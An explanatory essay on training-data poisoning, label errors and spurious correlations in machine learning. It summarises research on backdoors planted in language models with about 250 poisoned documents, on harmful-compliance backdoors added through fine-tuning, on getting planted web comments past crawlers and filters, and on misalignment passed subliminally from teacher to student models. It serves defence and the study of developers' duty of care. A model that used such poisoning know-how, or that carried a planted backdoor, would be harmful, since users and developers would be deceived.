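The damage may depend on the share of bad records or on their number, and the difference matters most for language models. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training text, the largest models are the safest, because nobody could plant enough poisoned text. Researchers had generally assumed a fixed share until Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

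They pre-trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 resulting set-ups three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

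The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test whether the backdoor worked, the team compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. With 250, the rise in perplexity at the end of training exceeded 200. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack did not require more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent, compared with 0.0035 percent for the 600-million-parameter model.

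The clean text doesn't dilute the poison, possibly because the two don't conflict. In the lender's archive, genuine records that never mention the broker can't contradict the fake ones, however many of them there are. Another possible reason, from Souly and colleagues, is that larger models learn more from each example, so they may also learn the attacker's pattern faster.

The team repeated the test with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model on data in which 0.1 to 5 percent of the examples were poisoned. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then trained it on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but three such runs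 were too few to show a pattern.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. For Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were much the same.

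The main experiment produced nothing worse than gibberish, which is a nuisance to users but does not deceive anyone. The harmful compliance came from poisoned fine-tuning data, which is usually harder for outsiders to tamper with than the web. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the safety training that a commercial chatbot goes through, and they call earlier evidence on that inconclusive. They also did not test more complicated behaviour, such as an agent that sabotages its task in one particular setting, which might take more poisoned examples. A model with 13 billion parameters is small for 2026, so any claim about the largest models is an extrapolation, though a flat trend over a twentyfold range of sizes is a good basis for one.

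### When the share matters

A theory from 2026 deals with the other kind of damage, a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The extra perplexity grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

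$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, which is odd. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$ around the best clean model, the damage should normally grow as $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter.

To explain the difference, they solve a much simpler model exactly, a linear regression in which extreme values are rare but carry much of the information. The training procedure clips those values at the level that best limits the damage. The damage grows as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ when each feature has only a few examples and as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ when each has plenty, where $q$ describes how quickly extreme values become rarer.

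With $q = 2$ the exponents are one half and one. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 then cuts the damage by a factor of 100 where data are plentiful, but only by a factor of 10 where they are scarce. This is because a single false example can dominate a feature that has three genuine ones but hardly affects a feature that has thousands.

This does not explain the 250 documents. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, they used larger shares of poison than studies of attacks do, and applying their regression to real language models depends on assumptions that they do not establish. But the two studies are compatible. In the experiments so far, whether a backdoor takes hold depends mostly on the number of poisoned examples, while general quality depends on their share. Because the employee wanted a backdoor, the number of fake records matters more for the lender than their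 share.

### From a comment section to a training set

An attacker who wants 250 documents in a training set has to post more than 250 on the web, because a crawler has to collect them, software has to extract the text, and filters then discard most of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much planted text gets through these steps if the attacker posts it as comments on other people's pages.

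Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 percent. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, so that nothing false went online. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5 percent passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives an estimate that planted comments would survive on 0.13 percent of the scanned pages.

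Even 0.13 percent of a web-scale collection is about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the training collection whose filters Graf and colleagues used. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail at once because the page has no comment section.

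The estimate's target of 250 poisoned documents comes from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words and appeared in the middle of someone else's page. It is not known whether 250 such comments would plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues also used only one set of filters, and some sites may block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show.

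They tested how a model is affected by planted comments that favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. A model with 1.3 billion parameters normally preferred the favoured company in 52.5 percent of comparisons. When planted text made up 0.1 percent of its training tokens, that rose to 71.5 percent. After ordinary instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, it fell to 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for a clean model. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. For this kind of poison, later training removes much of the harm, although nobody planned it as a defence.

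Plausible lies may also be harder to remove than gibberish. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

Some developers also face more risk than others. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could saturate the web more easily in a language with little text online, so developers of models for those languages are more exposed. Developers who publish their data sources and filters are also more exposed, because an attacker can test her text on the same filters first. It seems unfair that openness should increase their risk, since it also allowed Graf and colleagues to measure the problem.

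### Checking where data came from

Two kinds of defence work without identifying poisoned examples, unlike detectors, which look for signs of tampering in the data or the finished model.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend recording the data's provenance and attesting to its integrity. To do this, a developer records who supplied each file and when, and stores a fingerprint of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Before training, the developer computes each fingerprint again and leaves out any file whose fingerprint has changed.

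Some public data sets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the pages. Carlini and colleagues, cited by Graf and colleagues, showed that an attacker could buy expired addresses on such a list and put new content there. Checking each page against its old fingerprint stops this attack because the new content would not match.

A fingerprint can't help if the records were false from the start, as the employee's were. Provenance can still help after the damage by tracing a bad record to the person who entered it. On the security view, this is a large part of its purpose, because an attacker can't be held responsible without being identified.

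Developers have no equivalent of the lender's payment ledger for checking web data, so they have to rely on rougher signs of poisoning. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Rules like these would also discard much honest discussion.

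### Voting among separate models

The other defence accepts that some poison will get in and limits what it can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the following method:

1. Sort the training examples into $k$ separate parts by a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself, so that adding or removing one example never moves another.
2. Train one model on each part.
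3. Put every new case to all $k$ models and return the answer with the most votes.

An added or deleted example affects only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. That gives a guarantee for each individual answer. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the next has $n_2$, then, leaving aside a small correction for ties, the result can't change as long as the number of added or deleted examples is no greater than

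$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose there are 250 models, of which 130 vote for one answer, 89 for the next and 31 for others. An attacker can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up with each poisoned example, which reduces the lead of 41 by two. After 20 such examples the count is at worst 110 to 109, and the original answer still wins. A twenty-first could make it 109 to 110, so the guarantee stops at 20. An altered example counts as one deletion and one addition, so the guarantee covers only ten alterations.

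The proof makes no assumption about how clever the attacker is. It covers attacks that delete data, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes as little studied. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison. However, the method requires that the poisoned examples be few compared with the whole training set, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out.

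How well this defence protects a model depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images on a set of handwritten digits, 20 on German traffic signs, and only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) helps to explain the gap. If $N$ examples are split into $k$ parts, each model learns from only $N/k$, so the defence works well only when a model can learn the task from that few. Digits are much easier to learn from a handful of examples than photographs are.

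The method is hard to use for a large language model. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, an answer would need a lead of about 500 votes, which would require at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text or less. The method is also designed for choosing among fixed answers, so it suits a lender better than a chatbot.

### The cost for unusual applicants

If the lender splits its 10,000 loans among 250 models, each model learns from 40 loans. At a default rate of 10 percent, those include about four defaults, which is very little to learn from. In return, the split would protect the lender from the employee's tampering in many cases. If at least 176 of the 250 models would have refused one of her friends before she tampered with the data, her 50 fake borrowers could not have turned the refusal into an approval.

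But the guarantee applies to true records as well as false ones. Suppose that 50 real borrowers had irregular pay from agency work and all repaid their loans. At most 50 of the 250 models would have been trained on any of their records, and the rest would have learned to treat irregular pay only as a warning sign. A single model trained on the whole archive might have learned that agency workers are an exception. If 176 models would refuse the next agency worker without those 50 records, adding them can't change the result, for the same reason that the employee's fake records can't.

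Experiments confirm that splitting the training data reduces accuracy. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) tested the same kind of splitting as a way to delete a person's data without retraining everything. Accuracy fell more on complex tasks, such as sorting the photographs in ImageNet, than on simple ones, and the researchers linked this to the small number of examples of each class in each part. In *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026), a study of electrical faults, the split models were less accurate than a single model both before and after the poisoned data was removed. These results are for overall accuracy, which can easily hide a much larger loss among a few unusual cases.

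Small groups are the easiest to attack, because a few false records can outweigh their few true ones, and they also have the most to lose from a defence that ignores small numbers. A lender that adopts voting should at least have a person review the refusals of applicants who resemble few past borrowers, since voting protects the lender against the employee partly by disadvantaging these applicants.

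## Accidental contamination as a failure of care by developers

The lender accidentally imported 300 loans with their labels reversed, and people from the valley lost access to credit as a result. Those who treat this as the central case call the wrong negligence. In their view, developers owe the people assessed by their models the care that a reasonable person in the same job would take, and they breach that duty whenever an ordinary check would have caught the corruption.

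The charge concerns the missing check more than the mistake, so a great deal depends on which checks count as ordinary.

### "Bugs" and blame

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that the word "bug" helps people in computing avoid this charge. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, sets out her argument. On the account of blame she uses, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. But programmers describe bugs as "inevitable" and "endemic to programming", or as "natural hazards of any substantial system", which implies that nobody acted faultily. If the import error was just a bug, then nobody is to blame for the harm it caused and nobody has to answer for it.

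Nissenbaum did not claim that programmers could avoid every bug. Cooper and colleagues add that a new debugging tool can turn an unavoidable error into a sloppy one. Machine learning has also had the opposite effect, by giving developers a new excuse for errors. If they promise that a program for detecting skin cancer will be right 94 percent of the time, they can treat each misdiagnosis as statistically unavoidable because it falls within the expected 6 percent.

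The lender could say the same about the valley, since any credit model refuses some people who would have repaid. But a promised error rate covers only errors that occur at about that rate. When the model refuses nearly all the good applicants from one valley, chance doesn't explain it, and a lender can see this by breaking down its errors by area.

### Why nobody counted

Counting data by source is easy, so it is odd that developers skip such checks. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who build AI for health, farming, finance, public safety and other serious uses in India, the United States and East and West Africa. They were looking for "data cascades", in which a problem with the data sets off a series of increasingly damaging events. For example, developers used spotless images to train models that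 detect eye disease, and the models failed in clinics when the images had specks of dust on them.

Of the practitioners interviewed, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to show. About a fifth reported cascades caused by poor documentation between organisations. The lender had the same problem, because nobody told the engineer what the smaller firm meant by 1 and 0.

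The title quotes a developer who worked on healthcare in India. Publications and jobs came from building models, while improvements to data were hard to measure and brought little recognition. University courses used small, tidy data sets. Clients wanted impressive accuracy quickly, and many would not pay for careful labelling. Developers also had no good measure of data quality, so they used the model's accuracy instead.

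The researchers found their interviewees partly through personal contacts and relied on self-reports, so 92 percent is not an estimate for the whole industry. Still, the finding is a problem for the negligence view, because if almost everybody neglects data, a developer who does the same seems to be taking ordinary care. The usual answer is that ordinary care means what a reasonable person would do, and a whole trade can fall short of that. Sambasivan and colleagues' finding that early checks could often have prevented the cascades supports this answer. They also found that many of the developers cared deeply about the people affected. In such cases much of the blame belongs to managers and clients who paid only for accuracy.

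### A corpus that nobody can read

Developers of large language models have a better excuse than the lender for not reading all their training data. The largest model in the experiment with 250 planted documents was trained on 260 billion tokens, or roughly 195 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 6,500 years to read them all, and that model is small by current standards.

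Even a collection that people can inspect is hard to correct. Researchers have used ImageNet, a set of photographs, to compare image classifiers since 2012. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel its validation set of 50,000 images. The team expected to write the guidelines once, but new pictures kept raising questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face, so they had to revise the rules and go back over earlier images. They concluded that nobody can realistically annotate a collection of that size in one pass, because many errors appear only during the work.

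Developers can take care over a corpus without reading all of it. If 1 percent of the documents share a defect, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample that size would almost certainly miss 250 planted documents among millions, but accidents are often more widespread, because one faulty script or confusing instruction affects thousands of records in the same way. Developers can therefore be excused for missing a rare bad document in a large corpus, but not for never looking. Sampling only works if the reader can recognise the defect, which is not always possible.

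### What audits of real labels have found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found an average label error rate of at least 3.3 percent across ten widely used test sets. A program picked out suspicious labels, five online workers reviewed each one, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. The error rate ranged from 0.15 percent in a set of handwritten digits to about 10 percent in QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches, and was about 6 percent in ImageNet. Most of the errors were systematic confusions between similar classes.

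These errors could lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. Larger models were better at reproducing the mistaken labels, so they scored well on the faulty test and worse after people corrected it. On ImageNet, a small model would outperform a larger one if the share of mislabelled pictures rose by 6 percentage points.

Newer audits have found more errors. Volkov and colleagues had people examine every picture in the ImageNet set and judged about 12 percent of the original labels incorrect, roughly twice the earlier figure. The definitions of an error differ, but the 2021 team had checked only the labels that their program flagged, so they would have missed any other errors. Another 2026 audit, *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that defeat image classifiers. Of the 5,464 pictures that it could compare with the new annotations, 32 percent had no correct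 label, so many of the pictures counted as hard only because the accepted answer was wrong.

AI models can now do some of this checking, but they miss many errors. In the same audit, the researchers had two AI judges examine the pictures and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. About three quarters of those rejections were right, but they caught only 40 percent of the wrong labels. A developer could reasonably use such judges to decide where people should look first, but not to certify a data set as sound.

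### Confident learning

The program in the 2021 audit used a method called confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe in *Confident Learning*. It needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities:

1. Divide the data into several parts. Train a model on all the parts but one, have it predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that has not seen it.
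2. For each label $j$, average the probability that the model gives to $j$ over the examples that carry that label. This average is the threshold $t_j$.
3. Flag an example if the probability of some other label reaches that label's threshold. If several labels reach theirs, take the most probable one.
4. Count the flagged examples for each pair of given and suggested labels, and use the counts to estimate how often people mistake one class for the other.
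5. Remove the likely errors, give the remaining examples in each class more weight to make up for the missing ones, and train again.

In symbols, the threshold is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j;\,x)$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$ and $\hat p(j;\,x)$ is the predicted probability that $x$ belongs to class $j$.

Suppose the lender's model gives "repaid" an average probability of 0.80 among loans with that label, and "defaulted" an average of 0.65 among loans labelled "defaulted". If the model gives a loan labelled "repaid" a 0.72 chance of default, the method flags it as a probable default because 0.72 is above 0.65. The method does not flag a loan labelled "defaulted" with a 0.72 chance of repayment, because 0.72 is below 0.80. The model generally gives higher probabilities to repayments than to defaults, so the method requires a higher probability to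 flag a loan labelled "defaulted".

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. In ImageNet, a leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", whoever took the picture. The import error breaks this assumption because all the wrong labels come from one place. Suppose the model has learned the valley's recorded default rate and gives every borrower there a 0.90 chance of default. Of the 300 imported borrowers, 270 repaid but are labeled "defaulted". Their labels match the predictions, so the method does not flag them. It flags the other 30, who defaulted but are labeled "repaid". If the lender corrected those 30 labels, each correction would be accurate, but the archive would then show that all 300 borrowers had defaulted.

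The simple count by source would have found the problem that the sophisticated method misses. This supports the negligence view, because the lender could have protected the valley without a research team.

### From a bad output back to the data

Sometimes the first sign of a fault is a complaint. If an applicant from the valley with a good income asks why the lender refused her, the lender can try to find out which training records were responsible. Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to do this in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, using a technique from statistics. The exact test would be to delete one record, train the model again and see whether the prediction changes, then do the same for each of the other records. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

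$$s_i = \nabla \ell_{\text{out}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla \ell_{\text{out}}$ of the prediction in question, which is a list of how much its loss would change if each parameter changed slightly.
2. Compute the same kind of list, $\nabla \ell_i$, for training record $i$.
3. Adjust for the rest of the data with the matrix $H$, which describes how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Where it rises sharply, one record can't move them far.
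4. Rank the records by the score $s_i$.

According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that the model would be less confident of its prediction without that record. If the records are ranked by their scores for the applicant's refusal, loans from the imported file should fill the top of the list. An engineer who checked where those loans came from would soon find the reversed labels.

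However, the estimate is meant for small changes. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that it can be inaccurate for a whole group of records, because removing them may change the parameters a lot. The lender should therefore confirm the result by training the model once without the 300 loans, which takes very little computation for a small model.

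For a language model, the amount of computation is a serious obstacle. $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 13 billion parameters it would have about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ entries. Researchers use approximations that avoid writing it out. Even so, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was limited to models smaller than the AI assistant whose answers it was meant to explain. The patterns of influence changed with model size, so it was unclear how far the conclusions applied to the assistant. Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, retraining models to confirm the estimates took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

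A lender that doesn't trace a complaint to its source can't plead expense. A chatbot's developer often can, at least for an ordinary complaint.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Developers now train many models on text that other models wrote. Repeated rounds of this can degrade a model, but even one round can pass on a trait that no reader would notice in the text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

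1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student in many different ways to name its favourite animal.

The student often outputs "cat", but Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that how often depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences. When they adjusted all of a student's parameters, it output "cat" 3 percent of the time. They trained other students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common technique that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a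 small addition to them. With the smallest possible addition, the student output "cat" 87 percent of the time.

A careful developer would expect the opposite, because limiting how much a model can change usually limits side effects. Feng and colleagues got similar results with other restraints on training. More data also strengthened the effect, provided the examples were new and not repeats.

Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters in practice. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. In their tests it was strongest with medium-sized LoRA additions, and it mostly vanished when the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) differed from the one used in training. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under the training prompt but in only 13.0 percent with no prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent. Feng and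 colleagues dispute the result about size. When they tuned the learning rate for each size, the smallest additions transmitted the most. The dependence on the prompt gives little reassurance, because a developer might test a model without the prompt that customers will use and miss the trait.

A fondness for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which misaligned teachers passed on a statistically significant degree of misalignment to their students. The paper does not indicate that the amount was large. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same original model, which limits the danger.

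Under the negligence view, a developer who read those numbers and saw nothing wrong has to be excused. As Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, a standard audit of the data would not find the signal. They report that the gradients of some such data point towards the teacher's hidden trait, which may eventually give auditors something to measure. Until then, care has to begin with the teacher, because the developer chose it, can test it for bad traits before using its output, and can record which examples came from it. Feng and colleagues also recommend testing the student with everyday requests, such as asking for a short story, because some students that don't name the animal when asked directly still mention it elsewhere.

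### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can also make a model look better than it is. For about eighteen months, AI companies compared their models using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model is given a description of a fault and has to repair the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, giving its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

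OpenAI used one of its models to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problem text. Google's model reproduced the repair for one problem, including the line numbers, given only the problem's identification code. OpenAI also had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of these problems. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a model that solves the problem as described may fail unless it has memorized the original repair. Epoch AI, which evaluates models independently, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

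The leak itself is hard to call negligent, because developers want their models to learn from public code, and the repairs were part of that code. OpenAI recommends that people who publish tests protect them with passwords, and that developers strictly filter out documents containing canary strings, which are unique markers that test authors insert so that their tests can be filtered out. A developer who ignores those markers is careless. But the markers are in the benchmark's files, so filtering for them would miss the original repair in the software project's own code. Continuing to advertise the score after learning of the leak would be a clearer failure of care, since customers would rely on that score.

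OpenAI had also taken care when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, but flaws still got through. The replacement it recommended, SWE-bench Pro, was no better. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the replacement's 731 public tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. AI agents did much of the inspection by running tests and examining failed attempts, and engineers reviewed the tasks the agents flagged. OpenAI observes that such flaws have quickly become easier to detect. If so, a developer who skips this inspection in 2027 will have less excuse than one who skipped it in 2024.

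### Relabel, remove or retrain

Relabelling is the right repair when somebody can establish the true answer. The lender can do that for the valley by swapping 0 and 1 in the imported file. Deleting the file would also remove the errors, but the lender would lose nearly everything it knows about borrowers there. In the 2021 audit, Northcutt and colleagues replaced a label when most reviewers agreed on a different one and removed the example when the reviewers could not agree. Reviewers can agree on a wrong label, however. Volkov and colleagues traced a photograph that ImageNet labelled a Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah and established that the snake was a sidewinder. The two species look almost identical to anyone but an expert.

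Removal suits examples with no right answer to restore, such as number sequences from a bad teacher or test questions in a training set. But neither relabelling nor removal changes a model that has already learned from the faulty data. The lender has to retrain its model, which is cheap, and should then reconsider the valley applicants it refused. For a large language model, full retraining may cost too much. A short round of fine-tuning on good examples sometimes suppresses the bad behaviour, as it did for the model that had learned from insecure code. Fine-tuning can't make a leaked test valid again, so developers should retire the test.

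Cleaning can also do harm. In the 2021 audit, on average only 51 percent of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong. It flagged some correct labels because the images were unusual, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. The loan labelled "repaid" with a 0.72 chance of default might likewise belong to an agency worker with irregular pay who repaid in full. If the lender deletes such loans automatically, the next model will have even less evidence that people like her repay, and it will flag the next such loan with more confidence. The lender should check each flagged loan against the payment ledger before deleting it.

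## Spurious correlations as decisions made for bad reasons

Checking the archive for errors would have helped the people in the valley, but not the nurse, because the records from the factory town are all true. Any complaint she has would be about the reason for the decision.

On this view, a lender wrongs an applicant when it bases its decision on a pattern that doesn't justify it, however accurate the model is. This is true even if the model is right about her. Suppose the nurse has gambling debts that the lender doesn't know about, and would have defaulted. Refusing her saves the lender money, but only by luck, and she can still object that the lender treated her as a laid-off factory worker.

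*The ethics of algorithms* (2016), by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, is a standard source for this view. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, which draws on their work, gives two objections to acting on correlations. The first is that the correlation may be spurious. The second is that even a strong correlation or a genuine causal finding may hold only for a population, while the action affects an individual.

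Both objections apply to the postcode, but the one about populations may rule out too much. Income also predicts default only on average, so a lender that took the objection literally would have to stop scoring applicants. Anyone who wants to condemn the use of postcode but keep income needs a way to distinguish them.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, for instance because it arose by chance or because a third factor produces both variables. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 200 papers, 65 of them closely, to see how machine learning researchers use the word. They found that researchers rarely deal with causes directly. Researchers reject a pattern because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, does harm, or is not one a human would use.

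These grounds often conflict, and Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness "is in the eye of the beholder". A program that picks job candidates exactly as human recruiters do will copy their prejudices. Abusive posts online mention minorities unusually often, so a filter that treats such mentions as a warning sign is using a pattern that holds on new data, but it will also delete innocent posts by and about the people whom the abuse targets. The postcode pattern held on new data until the factory's former workers found jobs or moved away.

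As with "bias", whoever calls a correlation "spurious" has to name a standard and defend it. Otherwise the nurse's complaint might be only a preference about how lenders should work. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) recommend that developers define the objective in advance and check whether the patterns the model has learned fit it. Their example is a program that should recognise attacks on a network but has learned the range of addresses from which most of the recorded attacks came. That range might be a good signal for a different purpose. They found spurious correlations in a fifth of the 30 leading security papers they examined.

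If the lender's objective is to predict who will default, it can use the postcode as long as doing so makes the predictions more accurate, but judging whether this applicant can repay requires some connection between the postcode and her.

### Prediction without a cause

The lender can reply that a model often doesn't need to use causes to predict well. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the light, but a model could predict tides fairly well from moonlight, because the moon will keep affecting both.

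Credit scoring is full of such patterns. A missed phone bill doesn't cause anyone to default on a loan, but a shortage of money can cause both, and it would be strange to forbid lenders to look at phone bills. So the demand for a cause is too strict. A better demand is that the pattern should tell the lender something about the applicant that it doesn't already know. The postcode stood in for a job at the factory. If it did nothing else, it should become useless once the lender knows whether the applicant lost such a job:

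$$P(\text{default} \mid \text{postcode},\ \text{job}) = P(\text{default} \mid \text{job})$$

If this equation holds, a lender that knows the nurse works at a hospital has no reason to consider her postcode. The lender's records don't include employers, so the lender can't check the equation against old loans, but it could easily start asking applicants where they work.

The equation might also fail. House prices may have collapsed when the factory closed, so even people with steady jobs can't sell their homes to pay their debts. In that case the postcode is real evidence about the nurse, and the complaint about bad reasons is weak. Someone who still objects would do better to argue from harm. According to the Council of Europe summary, an action can be discriminatory solely because of its effect on a protected group, even if the evidence for it is conclusive. The complaint about reasons is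 strongest against a lender that used a proxy when it could have asked for the fact itself.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Researchers call a rule that relies on a spurious correlation a shortcut, and it resembles a backdoor that nobody planted. Models easily learn shortcuts because training lowers the average loss, which depends on how often a pattern gives the right answer, regardless of why it does.

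Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds to study spurious correlations. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that about 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared over water and about 95 percent of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A model that uses only the background gets about 95 percent of the pictures right, so only the remaining 5 percent push it to learn about the birds.

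Even that incentive can fail, because a large network can memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues' standard model classified every training picture correctly, including the 56, so its training results did not reveal a problem. On new pictures it was right 97.3 percent of the time on average, but only 60.0 percent of the time in its worst group.

Networks also tend to learn simple patterns at the expense of complicated ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half. During training, either half was enough to predict the label. The networks relied on the digit, which is much easier to recognise. When the researchers later mixed the halves, accuracy in the worst group was zero.

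### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network that reads medical images still works at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images.

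The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the combined images only by hospital scored 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct more than 99.9 percent of the time for images from each. One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray.

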